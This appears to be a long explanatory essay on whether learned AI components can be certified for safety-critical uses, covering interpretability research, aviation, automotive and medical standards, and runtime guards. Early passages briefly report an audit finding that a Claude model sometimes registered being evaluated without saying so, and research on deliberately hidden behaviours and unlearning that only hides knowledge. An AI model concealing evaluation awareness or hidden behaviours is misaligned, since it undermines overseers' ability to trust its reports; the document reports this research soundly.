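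Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, asked whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. AI agents wrote the descriptions for a 35-billion-parameter model in which each token passes through only a selection of the network's blocks. Given only a description, another model was 95 percent accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. Tigges and colleagues then replaced neurons' strong activity with values guessed from the descriptions, which undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neurons off. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activity in the selected blocks raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

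The last figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), reports the same measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. On this evidence, researchers have more neurons to interpret in a larger model, even if each one is no harder to interpret.

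Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles. If only 2 to 4 percent of the poles are not understood, that still leaves some 65,000 to 130,000. Even a complete set of labels would not by itself explain a decision, which depends on how thousands of neurons act together.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team gave up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for more practical aims. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had also moved away from trying to explain networks fully, and towards safety work that should be useful within 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that interpretability tools are increasingly needed. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning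 may miss more.

One of these tools translates a network's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One describes a set of internal values in words, and the other tries to rebuild the values from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes registered that it was being evaluated but did not write this. The researchers confirmed the finding by other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward true descriptions.

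Reading neurons directly also has practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that developers had deliberately hidden in test models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Overall, Lindsey judges that tools for inspecting internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

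### What an explanation must establish

Most of these successes involved finding a fault, but a reliability claim needs evidence that dangerous faults are absent or rare. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate that a model has harmful aims, "but failure to do so tells us little". Likewise, finding the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study was a good reason not to use a model, but finding no such pattern would have been a weak reason to use one.

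Suppose engineers study a network that reads railway signals and conclude that it identifies them by lamp colour and fails only when glare hides the colour. Before relying on this explanation, they would have to show that it is accurate, not just plausible. They could repaint the lamps in test pictures, or switch off the neurons that seem to represent colour, and check whether the network's answers change as the explanation predicts.

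Engineers would also have to rule out other causes of failure, which is harder. A 2.9 percent rise in average loss suggests that weak neuron activity matters little for most text, but a fault that appears once in a million approaches to a signal would not show up in an average. The explanation would also have to hold on railway lines and in weather that nobody had studied. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers wanted interpretability because models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. If a neuron description is 95 percent accurate on one collection of text, that figure applies only to text of that kind.

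Finally, the engineers need numbers. If glare hides the colour on one approach in 10,000, and the network then guesses wrong half the time, glare causes one failure in 20,000 approaches. They can measure how common glare is with a camera beside the track, without waiting for the network to fail. To this they must add the risk that the explanation has missed something, which they can limit with the worst-case calculation described earlier for a shutdown system. If d is the probability of a missed fault, and q the chance that it causes a failure on any one approach, then after n failure-free tests it adds about d · q · e^(−nq) to the risk. The worst case is q = 1/n, which gives

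added risk ≈ d / (e · n), where e ≈ 2.718.

With a 1 percent doubt and 500 failure-free approaches, the added risk is at most about one in 136,000, and the total risk is about one failure in 17,000 approaches. By the 3/r rule, testing alone would take more than 50,000 failure-free approaches to support the same rate, so even an explanation that leaves some doubt can replace a great deal of testing.

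The same formula applies to the aviation target. If engineers were 99 percent sure of an explanation that implied a negligible failure rate, they would need about 3.7 million failure-free hours to bring the added risk below one in a billion per hour. Testing alone would take 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly 3.7 million hours in about 15 months, although the first passengers would fly before the evidence was complete. But nobody has shown how to justify 99 percent confidence for a network that reads camera images, whether it has ten thousand parameters or ten billion, and the larger network has far more places where a fault could be missed.

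## What certification requires of a learned component

Regulators approve conventional flight software through a disciplined development process, but several steps of that process do not make sense for a component whose behavior comes from training rather than from a programmer. Regulators are still working out replacements for those steps. So far they have restricted what learned components may do and whether the components may change in service, but they have not limited the number of parameters.

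### How conventional flight software gets approved

The main standard for software on airliners is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. A safety assessment gives each piece of software a level, based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

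| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |

Suppose an aircraft must warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The developers start with the requirement that the warning sound if the aircraft is low, the landing gear is up, and either the flaps are set for landing or the throttles are idle. They break this into detailed requirements, write code for each one, and record the links so that reviewers can trace every requirement to its code and every piece of code to a requirement. Reviewers also check each step against the one before.

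Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning has four yes-or-no conditions, which make 16 combinations, but five well-chosen tests are enough.

When developers change the program, they use the recorded links to find what else the change could affect, and repeat the reviews and tests for those parts. Together, these steps give reason to believe that the program does what the requirements say and nothing else.

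### Where the steps break down

Traceability is the first step that fails for a learned component. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards organisations, the US-based SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. In a progress report, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee says that engineers can trace source code to functional requirements but can't do the same for the low-level design that training produces. If one of the 13,305 parameters in the small control network is 0.37, no requirement explains why it isn't 0.36.

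DO-178C has a category for numbers stored separately from the code, such as settings that adapt one program to several aircraft. Developers must verify that those numbers are correct, but nobody can say what the correct value of a single weight would be, whatever the size of the network.

Structural coverage fails in a different way, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The program that runs a neural network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero. A single input runs every line, and one or two inputs will usually produce both outcomes of every decision in the code. Nearly all of the logic that testers want to exercise is in the weights, rather than in the branches as it is in conventional code. If somebody replaced all the weights with random numbers, the same tests would still achieve full coverage, although the network's advice would be worthless.

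Size is a bigger problem for reviews, at least in principle. At one number a second, a reviewer could read the small control network's parameters in under four hours, but would need about 32 years to read a billion. Neither reading would be useful, because the reviewer has nothing to compare the numbers with. A small model helps only if the reviewer understands what its inputs and terms mean, as was the case with the pneumonia model.

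### Changes that spread

Controlling changes to a system requires being able to confine their effects. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google explained why this is difficult in learned systems, using the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input's values changes, retraining can alter the weight on every other input. Changing the training settings or how the data is selected can have the same effect.

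The effect appears even in a model with two parameters. Suppose a component estimates a temperature as a weighted average of two equally noisy sensors. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If engineers replace the first sensor with one that has half the noise, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The second sensor has not changed, but its influence has fallen by more than half, so engineers need to redo any argument about how the component behaves when that sensor fails.

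Sculley and colleagues also warned about models that learn to correct other models. If a detector reports every obstacle 10 percent too close, a second component may learn to scale the distances back up. When engineers fix the detector, the combined system overestimates every distance by about 11 percent. The system is then more dangerous, even though the detector has improved and each component may have passed its own tests.

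Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher then at Facebook, described a related problem in an invited talk at the 2015 International Conference on Machine Learning. Engineers build large systems from modules that each have a contract, a guarantee of what the module will do. A sorting routine puts any list in order, even when used in ways its author never imagined. A trained object recogniser has only a weak contract, that it will usually be right if its inputs resemble the data its developers tested it on. A programmer who uses it for something new may get nonsense.

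The errors that weak contracts allow also accumulate when modules are chained. If ten modules are each right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 90 percent of the time. The real figure could be lower, because one module's mistake may give the next an input unlike anything in its training data. Neither Sculley's argument nor Bottou's depends on the models being large, though a general-purpose model that replaced several modules would remove some of the boundaries at which engineers can check intermediate results.

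### How engineers saw the problem in 2021

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) draws on specialists from companies such as Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. It covers systems at every level of criticality, but only models that finish learning before they enter service. It identifies two basic differences between machine learning and conventional software. Learning involves chance, and data rather than instructions determine the component's behaviour.

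Delseny and colleagues named seven main challenges. The table lists them beside what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked for three years later.

| Challenge | What the developer has to establish | EASA's approach in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How likely errors are in service | Bounds on the generalisation gap, checked with test data |
| Resilience | That the system stays safe after an error | Monitoring and measures to limit the remaining risk |
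| Specifiability | What the component must do | Written requirements and a defined set of operating conditions |
| Data quality and representativeness | That the data are accurate and match those conditions | Requirements on the data's origin, labels and coverage |
| Explainability | Why the component gives its answers | Separate explanations for engineers and users |
| Robustness | That it copes with unusual inputs | Tests with noise, bad weather and hostile inputs |
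| Verifiability | That it meets its requirements | Tests traced to requirements and operating conditions |

None of the seven challenges is model size itself. In an overview of techniques, Delseny and colleagues list "many parameters" as a drawback of neural networks and good performance on inputs with many dimensions as a strength. Linear models are easier to interpret and prove things about, but perform poorly on complex tasks.

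*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020. No method for certifying machine learning existed at that time. Many researchers were interested in the problem, but the datasets and types of model they studied varied little, and their links with industry were weak. They also tended to study topics such as robustness, explainability and verification separately, although a certification case needs them together.

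Tambon and colleagues also explained why existing standards were poorly suited to learned components. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, focuses on hazards from malfunctioning electronics. A learned component can cause harm without malfunctioning if its training produced behaviour that its developers did not intend. A newer automotive standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" included such hazards but had no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs.

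The FAA proposed a more flexible alternative to DO-178C based on three properties. The intended behaviour must be right, the implementation must match it, and anything in the implementation beyond that behaviour must do no unacceptable harm. This approach removes the need to trace each weight, but Tambon and colleagues found that it was hard to enforce without a clear checklist and had not been widely adopted.

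### What European aviation guidance asks for instead

The most detailed replacement so far is the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It gives applicants non-binding guidance. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements and performs adequately on new data. Ordinary development assurance still applies to the rest of the system.

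Developers first describe the conditions in which the component must work, called its operational design domain. For a camera that helps pilots land, this might include ranges for distance, visibility, brightness and vibration blur. The description determines which data the developers collect, which tests they run and what the system monitors in flight. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest proposal, reports that the agency now calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can check whether the component produced an answer under the declared conditions, even though they can't trace that answer to a rule.

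A list of conditions replaces part of what was lost, but it can require the component to recognise a runway at dusk in light rain without defining what a runway looks like in pixels.

EASA also requires developers to record where the data came from, check the labels, and show that the data represent the operating conditions. For safety-related uses, the test data must share no examples with the data used to train or adjust the model. If developers change the model because of a poor test result, they may need a new test set.

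Developers must also show that training is repeatable and examine how its result depends on random initial weights and small changes in the data. This addresses the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found, but only if developers compare the resulting models on difficult inputs as well as ordinary ones. They also test the model with sensor noise, extreme conditions, inputs from outside the domain and deliberately misleading inputs. Finally, they freeze the model, convert it for the aircraft's computer, and verify that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.

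EASA replaces code coverage with coverage of operating conditions, such as visibility. Developers must evaluate performance for every pair of these conditions in the operational design domain. If there are ten conditions, each divided into five ranges, there are 45 pairs and 25 combinations for each pair, or 1,125 cases to cover. Covering every combination of all ten conditions would take almost 9.8 million cases. Testing pairs is practical, but it could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. The number of cases does not depend on how many weights the network has.

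The guidance explicitly addresses model size in two places. One is an objective to provide quantifiable bounds on the generalisation gap. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models, such as neural networks, are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It therefore allows developers to use bounds calculated from a large, separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity.

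EASA also wants developers to choose a model complex enough to capture the pattern but not so complex that its results vary greatly with the training data. It notes that simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain, and it allows developers to choose one even if a more complex model is more accurate. This advice is sensible for a small task, but it follows the textbook account of model complexity, which the double-descent experiments complicated.

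### Two barriers that do grow with size

Large models face a hardware problem that small ones can usually avoid. The small control network's parameters take up about 53 kilobytes when stored as 32-bit numbers, so an ordinary flight computer could hold and run it. Large networks generally need graphics processors or similar chips, in which many calculations compete for shared resources. EASA notes that existing hardware guidance does not account for these chips' complex interference or for variations in the order and timing of operations, so approving them will require new guidance.

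Large general-purpose models also have abilities that the application does not need. EASA asks developers who buy a ready-made model to analyse its unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. In conventional software, that may mean disabling a module. But a language model installed to summarise maintenance reports can also write code and give medical advice, and no separate module contains those abilities. Shone and Dunlap found that most methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it, which suggests that deactivation would be difficult to demonstrate. A small network trained for one task largely avoids this problem, although the number of abilities a network has depends on its training data as well as its size.

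### Which aviation uses the rules admit

EASA sorts applications by how much authority the AI has. At level 1 it assists a person, who makes the decisions. At level 2 it can choose and carry out actions under a person's full oversight, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. The 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. It will initially accept airborne items no higher than level C if the model is trained on labelled data, or level D if the data is unlabelled. It cites limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. It does not accept models that continue to learn in service.

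The SAE and EUROCAE committee reached a similar position. Its draft standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, covers only models trained on labelled data and fixed before use. Developers can't use it for airborne items above level C, but for ground systems such as air traffic control it allows one more level than EASA's 2024 guidance. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

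Level C corresponds to major failure conditions, and 300,000 failure-free hours could support the failure rate that the FAA permits for those. A hazardous condition would require 30 million hours, so the present ceiling lies close to the point where direct testing stops being practical. Neither EASA nor the committee gives this as the reason for the ceiling, and an assurance level governs the rigour of development rather than a measured failure rate. But it makes the ceiling easier to defend, because below it operators can check the development process against results within a reasonable time.

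Europe is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, this work will build on the 2024 guidance. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and knowledge, and level 3 automation. The consultation closed on 12 August.

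According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal would admit ready-made models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality. It would also allow the required assurance to drop by one level if an AI system was shown to make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. The 2024 guidance had allowed no reduction for items inside the learned part. Both changes are evidence against the idea that a large model is unacceptable in principle.

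Large models can already contribute to aviation as tools. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that an AI tool may not need qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. Developers could use a trillion-parameter language model to draft flight software if the code then went through the usual reviews and tests. Without those checks, they would have to qualify the tool to a level that matched the risk.

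The FAA's position is less detailed. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which continue to change. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and build on experience, working within existing safety requirements and with industry standards. The roadmap is not a regulation and sets no limit on model size.

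Most aviation examples that regulators discuss are still projects. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists cameras that detect other aircraft or help with landing, maintenance inspection aids, and tools that help controllers resolve conflicts between flights. The 2024 guidance works through a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. EASA uses these case studies to develop the rules, and has not necessarily approved the products.

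### Cars and medical devices

Carmakers have put learned components into far more safety-related products. Many automatic emergency braking systems use neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. In Europe, authorities approve such systems partly by testing whether the car brakes for specified obstacles at specified speeds. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Neither process requires anyone to trace a network's weights to requirements.

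The automotive specification for AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends the standards on malfunctions and intended functionality to learned components. To follow it, carmakers have to build a safety argument from evidence about the requirements, data, training, testing and performance on the road. The specification is not a law, and it has no general limit on criticality like aviation's level C. A carmaker may therefore use a learned component in a highly critical function if the safety argument for the whole vehicle is strong enough. This usually requires other parts to limit the harm from the component's errors.

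Medical regulators go furthest in allowing change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, even one in the highest risk class. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks involved. It can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI covers both manual and automatic updates, so a device can learn in service within authorised limits.

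Such a plan might let a manufacturer retrain an image classifier for a new model of camera if the retrained version missed no more cases than the old one. Testing the whole component again, instead of trying to confine the change, deals with Sculley's problem, but only if the tests are sensitive enough and use fresh cases.

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, most of them in radiology. One of the best known is IDx-DR, which the agency authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first authorised device to give a screening result without needing a doctor to interpret the image. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it.

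IDx-DR therefore missed about one in eight patients who needed a specialist, a rate that no aviation authority would accept for a warning of imminent collision. That rate was acceptable for screening because the disease usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result are supposed to return in a year, and many would otherwise not be screened at all. The approval shows that a regulator can accept an opaque learned component for a medical decision, but it sets no precedent for roles in which failures must be extremely rare.

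| Rules | Highest criticality admitted | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance (2024) | Level C with labelled training data, level D without | Not accepted |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Level C for airborne items | Outside its scope |
| FAA roadmap | No fixed ceiling, but lower-risk uses first | Needs separate methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No general ceiling | Changes need a new safety assessment |
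| FDA change plans | All device classes | Allowed within an authorised plan |

None of these rules and plans sets a maximum number of parameters.

### Which barriers depend on size

A small model would make some of the work easier, especially if its inputs were a few meaningful measurements. But in a camera-based system, most of the barriers would remain.

| Barrier | Would it disappear if the model were small? |
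|---|---|
| Testing cannot demonstrate the rarest failure rates | No. The number of trials depends on the target rate. |
| Weights trace to no requirement | No. Training sets every weight, however few there are. |
| Nobody can fully specify a perception task | No. The difficulty is in the task. |
| Code coverage reveals little about behaviour | No. A few inputs run all the code in a network of any size. |
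| Retraining can change behaviour anywhere | No. It happens with two parameters. |
| The component offers only a weak contract | No, unless it has few enough inputs to check them all. |
| Data may not represent service conditions | No. A small model needs representative data too. |
| Reviewers cannot understand the model | Partly. A small model is readable if its inputs and terms have clear meanings. |
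| Bounds from training data are too loose | Partly. They tighten, but remain far from one error in a billion. |
| Formal proofs take too long | Partly. The inputs and the property to prove also matter. |
| Flight hardware cannot run the model predictably | Largely. A small network can run on a conventional processor. |
| The model has abilities that nobody needs | Largely, if developers train it for one narrow task. |

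## Building a reliable system around an unreliable model

Most of the barriers to certification concern the learned component by itself. Engineers who cannot remove these barriers can still limit how much of the system's safety depends on that component. According to the last premise of the argument against large models, this is impossible because nothing outside a model can make up for what its builders cannot show about it.

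Bloomfield and Rushby reject that premise but accept much of the rest. They think nobody can currently understand a learned component well enough to justify a very low failure rate, so they would trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. They object to learned components because developers arrive at their behaviour by experiment, not because the components are large. They mention networks with billions of weights, but add that support vector machines, an older and usually much smaller kind of learned model, are similarly hard to assure.

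The alternative is to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and analysis, as European aviation guidance tries to do. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice and expect real systems to combine both approaches, but they do not think assuring the model can yet support a claim that failures will be extremely rare.

Cofer (2023) describes using a verifier to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Developers can correct a fault like this once they know about it, whereas a guard has to catch unknown faults in flight. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) takes the second approach, accepting that the learned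 component "may still contain surprises" and relying on monitors to keep them from affecting safety.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, with a simpler, verified controller as backup. A switch monitors the system's state and hands control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it safe.

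Suppose a learned controller is driving a train towards a point where it must stop. If the speed is v, the brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow the train at a rate of a, the stopping distance is

v · t + v² / (2a).

A train moving at 40 metres a second, with a delay of 2 seconds and braking of 0.8 metres per second squared, needs 80 + 1,000 = 1,080 metres to stop. The guard can leave the learned controller in charge until the train is that distance, plus a margin, from the stopping point, and then apply the brakes. It needs only the train's speed and position and the location of the stopping point, so it works equally well whether the learned controller has 13,305 parameters or a trillion. But it does depend on the brakes, and if ice halves their effect, the train needs 2,080 metres and the guard acts far too late.

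*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. At each step, the system forms a plan that starts with the advanced controller's next command and continues with backup commands that lead to safety. A checker tests the whole plan against a model of how the system moves. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, the system follows the plan it stored at the previous step, which has already passed. The system therefore always has a checked plan for reaching safety, as long as it starts with one and the model of its motion is accurate. In simulation, groups of F-16 fighters flown by neural networks under this system did not collide, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

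A related guard has flown on a real aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Many times a second, Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately. The current state counts as safe if that manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to a condition in which it could remain safe. As the aircraft approaches the edge of this safe region, Guardrails gradually takes over, using a blend of the form

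command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is 0 when the aircraft is well inside the region and can rise to 1 at the edge.

Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and acceleration. Guardrails completed all 14 test points. In one test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both boundaries, although the aircraft bobbed up and down near them. The measured acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails limited only the commanded acceleration and used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds.

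The flights show that such a guard can work on a full-size aircraft against someone trying to defeat it. They provide little evidence about rare failures, since even 14 successes in 14 random trials would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent. The commands also came from a person rather than a neural network. Much of the result should carry over to a network, because Guardrails doesn't use any information about where the commands come from, but a network might produce sequences of commands that no pilot would try.

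### What a guard is worth

Multiplying failure rates makes guards look extremely powerful. If a model fails on one demand in 1,000 and an independent guard misses one of those failures in a million, the system fails on

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

of demands, or once in a billion. But if 1 percent of the model's failures also defeat the guard, the system fails once in 100,000 demands, or 10,000 times as often. A guard might miss only one in a million of the faults that engineers deliberately introduce in tests, and still miss one in 100 of the model's real mistakes because those tend to occur in harder situations.

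In Knight and Leveson's experiment with hand-written software, at least two of the 27 programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together in two tests. Language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. They would have agreed a third of the time if each had chosen at random among three wrong answers.

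Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Size may therefore be a disadvantage when a system uses one model to check another, because strong models often fail on the same questions.

Engineers could try to measure the overlap by collecting the model's failures and checking whether the guard catches them. The table applies the 3/r rule to a model that fails once in 1,000 demands.

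| Largest share of model failures that the guard may miss | Resulting system failures | Model failures the guard must catch without a miss | Demands needed to produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 demands | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million demands | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion demands | 3 million | 3 billion |

The last column equals the number of demands engineers would need to test the whole system as a single unit, so adding a guard doesn't avoid the limits of testing. Butler and Finelli found the same for redundant programs. Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers can still gain modest confidence that failures are independent. Simulation can produce model failures faster, but this helps only if those failures resemble the ones that occur in service.

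Improving the model may not make the system much more reliable either. Suppose its developers reduce the model's failures from one in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000, but fix only mistakes that the guard was already catching. The system still fails once in 100,000 demands, and the guard now misses 10 percent of the model's failures instead of 1 percent.

If the guard is simple enough, engineers can argue that it has no faults, including in its requirements, instead of measuring how often it and the model fail together. Let p be the model's failure rate and q the chance that the engineers are wrong about the guard. The guard catches every failure if they are right and, at worst, none if they are wrong, so the system's expected failure rate is at most p · q. This bound does not assume that failures are independent. With p at one in 1,000 and q at 1 percent, it is one in 100,000.

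Bloomfield and Rushby call such a guard "possibly perfect". A few hundred lines of code that compute a stopping distance could plausibly qualify. Reaching one in a billion this way would still require q to be one in a million, and no review is likely to justify that much certainty. Failure-free service could lower the remaining risk, but only after the system was in use.

### When the guard has to see

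A train's guard can measure speed and position with conventional instruments, but a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to know where the pedestrians are. Engineers turned to a learned model to solve that same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, from action, which decides what to do. Engineers can usually write a reliable program to check an action against the picture, but the check is useless if the picture is wrong.

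| What the guard relies on | Example | Assurance for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional sensors | A drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace | Strong |
| The main system's own learned perception | A program that checks a car's planned path against the objects the car has detected | Little, because an undetected pedestrian is missing from both |
| A picture combined from several different learned systems | The same check, using that combined picture | Weak |
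| The combined picture, plus conventional emergency braking | A car with three layers of protection | Strong for the hazards that the braking covers |

Combining several sensors can introduce new failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, another type of object and an unknown object, and it never established where she was heading. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving.

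Emergency braking based on simple sensors is the most obvious independent guard for a car, but it protects against only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers sorted them into 37 categories, and self-driving cars may add new categories.

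A guard with learned perception would notice more, but engineers would have to assure that perception too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of guards because it could make their behaviour unverifiable. Changing the task is often easier. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians in traffic, so a conventional guard can protect it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several conventional guards, each suited to a narrow situation such as slow traffic or an open highway, with a separate detector to choose between them. The detector's task is simpler than recognising everything on the road, but the detector would also need strong assurance.

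Guards can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If a guard checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million, it brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A less sensitive guard would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real obstacles.

Nuclear plants avoid frequent emergency shutdowns by using three layers of systems. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions leave the normal range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if necessary. The plant's safety case relies on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes shutdowns rare. In a car, the middle layer might change lanes early to avoid an object that the main system had mistaken for a cardboard box, so that emergency braking wasn't needed. This layer could use machine learning, because it would only need to make the conventional backup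 necessary less often.

The nuclear comparison has limits. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that reactors fail in a fairly limited number of ways, whereas AI systems vary widely in design and can fail in many ways. Duplicating hardware also helps less with AI systems, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes.

### When there is no safe state to return to

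Even a guard that detects every danger needs a safe action to take. A train can stop and a reactor can shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Guardrails could return the F-16 to level flight, but someone still had to land it. An airliner with a learned landing system can abandon an approach if it has fuel for another attempt, but without that fuel it may have to land.

Stopping is not always safe for a car either. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. In October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard fallback, but the car's designers had not allowed for a person trapped underneath.

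The fallback's reliability limits how often the system can use it. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, a target of one failure in a billion hours allows the guard to hand over control at most once in 100,000 hours. The model therefore has to be fairly reliable too, even if the guard catches every mistake.

The premise that nothing outside the model can compensate for its faults holds for roles where the guard can't detect the danger without another learned model, or where nothing simpler than the model can take over. It is false for roles such as keeping a train within its braking distance. The model's size doesn't affect whether the premise holds.

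### Checking the output before anyone relies on it

Many of these difficulties disappear when people can check a model's output before it enters service. The check can take weeks, a failed attempt wastes only time and money, and the model does not have to be running when a mistake would do harm. A model that produced nine faulty designs for every good one could still be useful if the check reliably rejected the faulty ones.

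If the model makes many attempts, the check must very rarely accept a faulty design. If it accepts one faulty design in 1,000, and the model submits 1,000 independent faulty designs, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes. Mathematical proof is attractive because a checker that works correctly will not accept an invalid proof, however many times the model tries.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that the language model Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. The work used existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude proved that the compiled test programs would not crash on any input below a certain size, and Rocq, an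 established proof checker, verified each proof.

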